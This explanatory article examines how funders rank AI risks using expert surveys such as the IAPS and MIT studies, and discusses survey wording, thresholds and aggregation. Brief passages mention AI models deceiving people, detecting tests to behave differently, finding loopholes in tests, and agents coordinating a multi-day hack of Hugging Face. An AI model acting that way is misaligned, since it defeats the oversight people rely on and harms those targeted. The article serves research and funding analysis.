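# Ranking AI capability risks by expert ratings to guide safety research funding

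## Why funders ask experts to rank AI risks

Expert ranking is a way to decide which possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) should get research money first. An organiser lists harms, or research projects that might prevent them, and asks people who know the field to score each one or compare them in pairs. The organiser then combines the answers into a single ranking. Recently, 53 specialists rated research areas for the *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and 272 experts rated 24 risks for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

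### What a capability risk is

A capability risk is a possible harm that arises from what an AI system can do. The term excludes harms caused by a lack of ability, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dosage, which better models should do less often. Capability risks tend to grow as models improve, because the same skills often make a model both useful and dangerous.

In cyber-offence, for example, a model that reads code well enough to repair it can also find the flaws that an intruder needs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still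 uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

Weapons design is another example. Models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and information about pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much material obstacles would still hinder a novice.

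A model could deceive people even if no user intends harm. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba warns of models that break out, deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. Part of this is already observable, as models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

### Who pays for the research

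Philanthropies, government institutes and AI companies all fund work on these risks. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Its September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and growing the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

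Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a charitable funding platform, gives estimates for other donors too. These are the larger ones:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
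| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because Manifund adds up all the grants listed for two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The growth is too large for these problems to explain. With smaller donors included, the estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

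The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for much of the increase. In June 2026 Zaremba, who runs its AI resilience team, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by November, according to Manifund.

Governments fund safety research largely through their own institutes. HM Treasury plans to give Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will support its new laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, rather than cash.

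American funding is much smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the equivalent federal centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and a House committee has advanced a bill to authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the proposal, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

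AI companies also study the safety of their own models. Zaremba calls their investment substantial but gives no figure. Their gifts to outside researchers are easier to trace. Some companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, give to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Governments and philanthropies also back the fund, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million.

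### Why the choice comes down to judgement

A funder with a billion dollars has to decide how much to spend on risks from pathogens and how much on risks from deception. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of choice among the key challenges for policymakers. In road safety or medicine, the funder would start from records of past harm. For AI, the most serious risks have the fewest such records. Scams and fake intimate images already harm people, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity is scarce. There is no data on AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

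Capability tests provide only part of the information funders need. A developer can test how many software flaws a model finds, or how well it answers questions about virology, but the score doesn't measure harm. To estimate harm, someone must judge how many people would misuse the skill, what would get in their way, how well defences would hold, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test results to predict real usefulness or risk. Tests often overstate what a model can do in practice, because real tasks are messier, but they can also understate the danger if a model detects the test and behaves differently in it.

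Funders also have to commit money before better evidence is available. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Coefficient Giving has chosen to act early because it thinks AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It approved another $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into the field 12 days after the first conversation, which was too soon for any study of outcomes to be ready.

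Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using material published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was referring to an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident falls well short of a permanent loss of control, but a funder who had set a budget based on the earlier assessment would have had reason to review that budget.

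Funders rely on judgement whether or not they run a survey. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Manifund could find three publicly named people working on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, against expected giving of $250 million. Asking dozens of outside experts the same question adds knowledge that a small staff may lack and leaves a record that other people can inspect and dispute.

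Funders turn to experts because data on outcomes is missing, but without outcomes the experts cannot find out when they were wrong, which is how people learn to judge well. This is a serious objection to relying on their rankings, which might reflect only what specialists happen to believe this year. How much more funders can learn from a ranking depends on how the organiser words the question, combines the answers and checks them.

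### Three forms of judgement

Suppose a funder asks one expert about the severity of three risks: a cyberattack carried out with AI, a pathogen designed with AI, and a model that deceives its operators. Severity here means how much harm to expect from each risk over the next five years. The table shows three ways to ask the question, with invented answers.

| Form | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
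| Scale rating | How severe is each risk, from 1 to 5? | Pathogen 5, deception 4, cyberattack 4 |
| Paired comparison | Which of these two is more severe? | Pathogen over deception, pathogen over cyberattack, deception over cyberattack |
| Ratio judgement | Which is more severe, and how many times more? | Pathogen 5 times deception, pathogen 10 times cyberattack, deception 2 times cyberattack |

Scale ratings are quick because each risk needs only one answer. But here the expert gave deception and cyberattack the same rating despite seeing a difference between them. The numbers also show only the order of the ratings, so a 5 does not mean a quarter more harm than a 4. The top of a scale can hide the largest differences. In the MIT study, a 5 meant catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a harm a hundred times larger would also get a 5.

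A paired comparison asks an expert which of two risks is worse. This breaks ties between risks with the same rating, and the expert doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. But it can require many questions, because a list of *n* risks contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three risks make 3 pairs, while 24 make 276, so organisers with long lists usually ask each expert about a sample. Paired comparisons also don't measure how much worse one risk is than another. An expert who thinks a pathogen is slightly worse than a cyberattack gives the same answer as one who thinks it is a thousand times worse.

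Ratio judgements show how much more severe one risk is than another, which matters to somebody dividing a budget. They also let the organiser check each expert for consistency. An expert who rates the pathogen 5 times as severe as deception, and deception 2 times as severe as a cyberattack, should rate the pathogen 5 × 2 = 10 times as severe as a cyberattack. An answer of 30 would be inconsistent with the first two. However, ratio questions are harder to answer, because an expert who is sure that a pathogen is worse may have little basis for choosing between five times and fifty.

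### Three sources of a wrong ranking

Every expert's ratings contain some random error. An expert who rates cyberattacks a 4 today might rate them a 3 next week without learning anything new. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this error because ratings that are too high tend to offset ones that are too low. If the raters' errors are independent and similar in size, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the average of 25 ratings is five times as precise as a single rating.

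Raters also differ in how they use the scale. Two experts might agree that the pathogen is worst, deception next and cyberattack last, but a generous rater scores them 5, 4 and 3 while a strict one scores them 3, 2 and 1. If both score every risk, the averages are 4, 3 and 2, which preserves the order. But with a long list, experts often score only some of the risks. If the generous expert gives deception 4 and cyberattack 3, and the strict expert gives the pathogen 3 and deception 2, all three risks average 3, even though both experts agree on the order. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because experts don't choose numbers. Ratio judgements bring some of it back, since one person's "ten times" may be another's "three times".

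Shared error is a mistake about an item that many raters make in the same direction. Suppose all the experts have read the same test results for a model, and the results are reassuring only because the model recognised the test. They will all rate deception too low, perhaps by a full point. Averaging cannot remove this error, however many raters there are, because none of them err in the opposite direction. The organiser may not notice the error, because the raters agree with each other and close agreement is easily mistaken for accuracy.

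### The steps of a rating exercise

An organiser who wants to limit all three kinds of error works roughly in this order:

1. Choose the items, and word the question so that every rater answers the same one.
2. Collect the judgements, as scale ratings, paired comparisons or ratio judgements.
3. Turn comparisons, where the raters have made them, into a ranking of the whole list.
4. Combine raters who disagree, allowing for differences in how they use the scale.
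5. Look for assumptions that the raters share and that could push them all the same way.
6. Test the raters on calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will.
7. Use the results to divide the budget, which also requires an estimate of how much progress money can buy on each problem.

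## Choosing the items and wording the question

The organiser of a ranking has to decide which items to list, what the experts should judge about them, how bad a harm must be to count, and what unit to measure it in. Two careful organisers could choose differently and get different rankings from the same experts.

### The list of items

Experts can rank only the items on the list. IAPS limited its survey to technical work on or around AI models and left out governance, so a funder can't use the results to compare technical research with policy work. IAPS drew its first list from the literature and revised it with about 15 experts, ending with 105 research areas. Respondents still suggested 16 more.

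The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used an existing list that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The survey was already long, and finer categories would have made it longer, so "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing an off-the-shelf AI tool.

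Broad categories tend to rank higher because they contain more ways for things to go wrong. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over five years is 5% from an AI-designed pathogen and 4% from an AI cyberattack, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%. A single item covering both would rank above another risk at 7%, even though each would rank below that risk if listed separately.

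Merging can also change the result when experts vote for their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a common set of facts, got 21.6%. An organiser could reasonably have merged those two. The merged item would have scored 43.7% if nobody had chosen both, and it would have come first unless nearly four in five of those who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. (This ignores what people who chose both would have done with their spare vote.)

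Categories can overlap, too. In the MIT study, a harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. It belongs under dangerous capabilities if it could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly fits both. Deception also appears in the descriptions of both dangerous capabilities and misalignment. The team chose this list partly because its categories were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but the list's creators had only put each risk in the category it fitted best.

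The items on dangerous capabilities and on weapons and cyberattacks both ranked near the top for severity. They may be two separate risks, or they may partly be the same risk counted twice. The IAPS list has similar pairs. "Cyber evaluations" is close to "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities", and IAPS notes that monitoring AI agents overlaps with controlling untrusted models. A funder who gave each item a full share of money might pay twice for much the same work.

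### How a list can influence the answers

The way an organiser divides the possibilities into categories can affect the probabilities experts give, even when the categories don't overlap. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's estimates lean towards an equal split over the listed categories, an effect called partition dependence. They think people start from the equal split and then adjust too little for what they know.

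Suppose an organiser asks which kind of AI disaster will happen first and offers four answers: cyberattack, pathogen, deception or something else. An equal split gives cyberattack 25%. If the organiser replaces "cyberattack" with three answers, for attacks on power grids, banks and hospitals, the three start with 50% in total. Fox and Clemen found that the bias towards an equal split shrinks as people know more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

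A small change in wording can shift people's probability estimates. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two outcomes and start near 1/2. If they are asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start near 1/7. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several earlier experiments on this effect with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the effect for probability estimates, though it was weaker than in the original experiments, and found no consistent support for it when people chose between bets.

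The same bias can affect budgets. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that grouping options differently changed how people divided money among beneficiaries. Williams et al. (2020) mention hypothetical gifts to charities as another example. If an organiser asked experts to divide $100 million among three cyber items and one on pathogens, cyber would probably get more than if it were a single item. The effect should be smaller among experts, since Fox and colleagues found it weaker in people with relevant experience.

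Partition dependence could also have affected the MIT severity estimates. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea might put 20 points on each level, which gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. If experts leaned even partly towards that split, their estimates for unlikely catastrophes would be too high, probably most so for the risks they understood least. The size of this effect is unclear because every expert used the same five levels. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for estimating and correcting such bias in online surveys, along with the influence of a person's earlier answers.

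### The quantity the experts judge

"Which risk matters most?" could mean several things, so the organiser has to choose one quantity. These are four that a funder might want:

| Quantity | What the expert judges | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm a risk will cause | MIT: how likely is each of five levels of harm over the next five years? |
| Importance | How much harm would be avoided if a research problem were solved and the solution used | IAPS: do you agree that this "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm"? |
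| Tractability | How much progress a stated sum would buy | IAPS: do you agree that about $10 million more over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements"? |
| Value of a past grant | How much good a grant did that would not have happened without it | Which of these two grants did more good? |

Severity and importance can give opposite rankings. Suppose pathogens will cause 100 units of harm and deceptive models 40. Suppose also that solving the main research problem on pathogens would prevent 5% of their harm, or 5 units, while solving the main one on deception would prevent half, or 20 units. The research on deception is then more important, even though pathogens are the more severe risk. Tractability could reverse the order again if $10 million would barely advance the work on deception. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well mitigations would work or how tractable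 each risk was, so they caution that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than costs and benefits.

Another limitation of the IAPS wording is that it doesn't measure how much a solution would reduce risk. Experts rated their agreement with each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (5). If an expert gives a 5 to the statement that a solution would reduce risk significantly, the rating shows confidence that the reduction would be significant, but not how large it would be.

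Even when a grant's work is finished, an expert judging it has to imagine what would have happened without the money. The organiser also needs to say whether to judge the result or the decision to fund the work, since the result doesn't always reflect how sensible the decision was. If a grant did a lot of good, the next dollar to the same group might still do less, because the group's best work may already have funding.

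Vague words in the question make the rankings harder to interpret. In the MIT study, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when experts chose the risks that concerned them most, but 20th when they rated severity. "Concern" may include things that the severity scale leaves out. But the wording might not explain the whole gap, because all the experts answered the question about concern, while only those with relevant expertise rated the severity of each risk.

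### How bad a harm must be to count

IAPS defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The MIT threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is 10,000 times higher for deaths but only 10 times higher for money.

If the deaths and the dollars in each threshold represent equal harm, the implied value of a life is $100 million in the IAPS threshold and $100,000 in the MIT one. Neither team proposed these values, but they affect which risks can reach the threshold. A risk that mainly costs money reaches the MIT threshold more easily than one that mainly kills people, and the reverse is true for IAPS.

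Moving a threshold can change the order of the risks as well as their scores. Here is an invented example:

| Risk | Chance of losses over $10 billion | Chance of losses over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | 60% | 2% |
| AI-designed pathogen | 8% | 6% |

Raising the threshold moves the pathogen ahead of fraud to first place. Saeri and colleagues faced a similar choice when they tested their survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. The threshold for a financial catastrophe was then $10 billion. The testers found this too low, and some risks already cause more damage every year, so the team raised it to $100 billion.

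The level below, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit any level. The team could have added a sixth level but decided that the extra effort for experts would outweigh the gain in precision.

The scale also doesn't specify whether to count losses per year or in total. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the harm from discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. As a yearly figure, $20 billion falls in the gap, but over five years it adds up to $100 billion, where the catastrophic level begins.

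Comparing harms of different kinds is even harder. The scale covers ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy, and its top level includes both a million deaths and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths. If so, scoring it the same as a million deaths understates risks to democracy relative to those from pathogens. Experts may also have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture or count.

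Some items don't fit such a scale. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten areas covered. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

Surveys are also hard to compare when they set different thresholds for a catastrophe. The MIT experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, whereas estimates in earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which was 800 million deaths in at least one tournament. In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below the 10% level they used to identify the most worrying ones.

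### The time horizon and the scenario

The MIT experts judged harm over five years, from late 2025 to late 2030. The team worried that a three-year horizon would make experts focus too much on current systems, and that 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers much more useful. A shorter horizon gives more weight to risks that already cause harm, such as fraud, and less to risks from systems that nobody has built yet.

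IAPS set a two-year horizon for tractability and acknowledged that this disadvantages slow research. Its importance question had no horizon, so one expert could have considered harms over the next three years and another over the next thirty, and their ratings would have gone into the same average.

Experts also need to know what to assume about everyone else's behaviour. Saeri and colleagues asked about severity in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current efforts but add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

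The scenario changed the ranking. Competitive dynamics, where developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity under business as usual. With mitigations, their chance of causing a catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7%, below environmental harm at 12%. A funder who expects governments to act would therefore give competitive dynamics less priority than one who doesn't.

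The team kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence experts without meaning much to them. As a result, each expert could imagine different policies. Two people might disagree about the remaining risk simply because one had pictured strict licensing and the other a voluntary code.

### The unit

Funders usually think in dollars, but a dollar is worth more to a small organisation than to a foundation with a billion to spend, and its value also depends on who spends it. An expert asked whether a project is "worth $1 million" therefore has to guess whose million the organiser means.

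Measuring risk in percentage points avoids this problem and allows direct comparisons between very different projects. If one grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 points and another by 0.01, the first is worth twice as much. But few people can confidently tell such small numbers apart. Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. Cutting a 20% risk by 5 percentage points leaves 15%, while cutting it by 5% leaves 19%.

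A third option is to compare everything with one reference item. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods against one extra researcher trained by a programme like MATS, which prepares people for alignment research. A respondent might say that one new AI journalist was worth two new researchers. The blogger chose this unit because the respondents might manage very different amounts of money. One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker with similar values, which let the blogger convert the answers into dollars.

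A reference item only works if all raters picture the same thing. One commenter thought that even very strong technical researchers could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. It helped that the survey specified a typical graduate of the programme, rather than the extra one it could admit with slightly more money. But commenters were still unsure whether "creating" a researcher meant recruiting and retraining someone or paying for their whole development, and whether some items meant a year of work or a whole career.

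The clearest example of a confusing unit was the item "Improve US AI policy 5 percentage points". One commenter took it as a 5% improvement in the AI policy of the world's most powerful government, which would be enormously valuable, and found it absurd that respondents valued this about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. Another thought the government's competence on extreme AI risks was close to zero, so improving it by 5% would be easy, a reading that makes the item almost worthless.

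The survey did define the term. The definition, quoted in the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, was that the centre of the range of possible US policies would move from the 50th-percentile outcome to the 55th, by the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. The second commenter found this clearer but still saw little value in it, because they expected outcomes within those percentiles to be fairly similar. Someone else replied that the definition was still poor.

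Even with this definition, experts who understood the question in the same way could give very different answers. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, moving its centre from the 50th to the 55th percentile improves the expected outcome by about 0.126 standard deviations. Suppose two experts score outcomes on the same scale. One thinks policy could turn out very well or very badly, with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the shift is worth about 5 points. The other expects a standard deviation of 4 points, so the shift is worth about half a point, a tenth as much. A named event, such as Congress passing a particular law on testing AI models, would have given the experts something more definite to value.

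### A checklist for a well-posed question

An organiser can check most of these points with a handful of test respondents before the survey opens.

- **Same meaning:** When test respondents explain the question in their own words, do they all describe the same thing?
- **Items:** If you merge two similar items or split a broad one, does the top of the ranking change?
- **Overlap:** Does an awkward case, such as a bioweapon made with AI's help, belong to only one item?
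- **Quantity:** Does the question ask about one thing only, and is it what the funder needs to know?
- **Scale:** Does every amount of harm have a place, and is it clear whether to count it per year or in total?
- **Equal levels:** Would the experts really consider two harms at the same level equally bad?
- **Assumptions:** Does the question give an end date, and say what governments and companies will do in the meantime?
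- **Unit:** Could someone check later whether one unit of the thing had actually happened?

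## Rating risks and research areas one at a time

Both IAPS and Saeri and colleagues used scale ratings and published ranked lists that a funder could use immediately. But many of the rankings depend on very small differences in ratings, and sometimes on one person's answer.

### How IAPS collected its ratings

Between December 2024 and February 2025, IAPS invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers it had chosen as examples of work in each area. Only 53 took part. Each picked one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise, such as hardware security or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). They then gave the research areas in those categories scores from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, and could skip any they didn't know well.

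Rating a category took about ten minutes, so rating the whole list would have taken more than three hours. Letting experts choose categories saved them time but left few ratings for each area. The 53 experts made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per expert and five per area. IAPS contacted 45 of the 515 people late in the survey to fill gaps, but 29 of the 105 areas still had too few ratings to rank.

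Those 29 include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They are missing from the ranking because hardly anyone rated them, so a funder shouldn't read their absence as a low score.

To rank the other 76, IAPS multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability. It called the result "promise", which can be at most 25. These areas came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

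| Research area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| CBRN evaluations | Testing models' abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception and related abilities | Testing for scheming, persuasion and awareness of being in a test | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
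| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | Building automated tools that track what agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

All five are ways to find out what models can do or what they are doing. Work on the theory of machine learning ranked last. Research on how training algorithms search for a good model got the lowest score, 4.67.

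One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities could also help developers build dangerous ones, which might cancel out the safety benefit. The survey could not record this concern as a number, because an expert who thought a line of research would increase risk could only "strongly disagree" that it would reduce risk, and that answer still counts as 1 point.

### How much one answer can change

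Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it the maximum score of 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its mean importance would have been 4.33 and its promise 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.42, dropping it to sixth place. Even a single 4 would have moved it out of first place.

Research on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured ranked sixth, with 16 ratings on each question and a promise score of 18.59. If one rater had scored its importance two points lower, its promise score would have dropped by only 0.53, compared with 2.83 for the top area. Its raters also agreed closely. A funder therefore has better evidence for this area's high score than for the top area's.

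Small groups of raters produce extreme averages more often than large groups do, and the eight areas with only three importance ratings include both the top two areas in the ranking and the bottom three. The bottom three all belong to one category, so the same three people may well have rated them all. If those people were strict raters, that alone could have pushed the whole category down.

Experts were mostly judging their own fields, which may also be a problem. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. IAPS takes this as a strong sign that good funding opportunities exist. It could also mean that few people think their own field is a poor use of money. The survey was anonymous, so IAPS couldn't check whether experts favoured their own work.

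### Multiplying importance by tractability

Multiplying makes sense if the two numbers measure real amounts. If solving a problem would prevent 20 units of harm, and $10 million would achieve a tenth of the solution, the money might prevent about 2 units, assuming partial progress brings proportional benefits. But IAPS multiplied levels of agreement with two statements, so the product isn't an amount of harm.

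The scale's starting point is also arbitrary. "Strongly disagree" counts as 1, so an area that money couldn't advance at all could still have a promise of 5. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 would fix that, and the top 11 areas would stay in the same order. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them would also leave the same five areas at the top, though CBRN and deception evaluations would tie for second. The leading areas scored well on both questions, so these changes hardly affect their ranking.

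The arithmetic matters more for areas with one high score and one low one. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Building AI systems whose safety people can verify scored 3.92 and 3.33. Both have a promise of 13.06. But if each extra point meant ten times as much importance or tractability, access control would be worth about 1.8 times as much as verifiable systems. The survey can't show whether a point means that much, or whether it means the same on both questions.

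The areas with equal scores also differ greatly in how much the experts agreed about them. Experts disagreed most about verifiable systems. The spread was so wide that, on each question, at least one of the 12 raters must have answered 1 and at least one must have answered 5. A funder might want to hear from raters at both extremes before deciding.

### Two areas below the cut-off

IAPS reports that its 15 most promising areas all averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two areas in its table averaged below 4 for tractability: research on safety when several AI agents interact (3.86) and research on how language models reason (3.50).

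Applying the cut-off to the full results also gives exactly 15 areas, but it replaces those two with "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols", ranked 16th, and "pluralistic value alignment", ranked 19th, which is about designing AI for people with different values. The published table matches the top 15 areas by promise alone, so the most likely explanation is that IAPS forgot to apply the cut-off.

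Research on how models reason appears in both the table of the most promising areas and a table of areas that are important but hard to advance. A funder who read only one of those tables could easily misjudge the area.

### Important areas that $10 million may not advance

The table of hard areas lists those where importance exceeded tractability by the most:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
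|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in isolated, confidential hardware | 4.57 | 3.43 |
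| Detecting tampered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Six of these nine areas protect models, or the computers they run on, from theft or tampering. Access control tied with deception evaluations for the second-highest importance score in the survey, but it ranked 44th for promise because of its low tractability.

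An expert who gives a low tractability score may think that the problem needs $100 million, that it needs ten years, or that lack of money isn't the obstacle. IAPS favours the explanation that these areas need more money and time, and recommends large coordinated programmes over two to five years. If IAPS is right, funders who give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year should take this table as seriously as the top 15. Asking the experts a second tractability question, about $100 million, would have helped to show whether IAPS is right.

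Few experts responded, so IAPS asks readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. The list was also out of date by the time IAPS published the results in May 2025, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised problems that the list didn't cover.

### How the MIT experts expressed uncertainty

The MIT team had many more raters, with 272 experts from 37 countries answering between September and November 2025. At least 34 experts rated each risk, more than twice as many as in the largest group in the IAPS survey.

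For each risk in their field, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" went up to a million deaths.

One expert on discriminatory AI, quoted anonymously by Saeri and colleagues, put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, the expected severity is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. On an ordinary scale the expert would probably have answered 3, and that answer would not have shown the 30% chance of severe harm.

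The team averaged these estimates across the experts on each risk. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, assuming nobody adds new measures against them. The intervals apply to the chance of a catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
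| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The mean ratings in first and fifth place differ by only 0.05, so one person could change the order even with dozens of raters. If one of the 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics had placed all their points two levels lower, that risk's mean rating would have dropped by 2 ÷ 68, or about 0.03, moving it from joint first to fourth.

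The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling its own experts. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different group of similar people, but they can't reveal a mistake that most of the group makes. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the gap of 4.9 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could easily be due to chance, but that the gap of 8.7 points between dangerous capabilities and false information probably isn't.

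These percentages are averages of the probabilities that experts gave to a catastrophic outcome. Experts did not have to choose a single level, although MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page of results, describes the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert saw roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, or that a fifth were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply on this number, so the average may describe few of them well.

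### Why mean severity can hide catastrophes

Mean severity treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. This can put risks in the wrong order for a funder who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes. Here are two invented risks:

| Risk | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.4 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 |

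Risk B ranks higher. But suppose a substantial harm kills 50 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 2 million. The expected number of deaths is then about 400,000 for A, which is 80 times the 5,000 for B.

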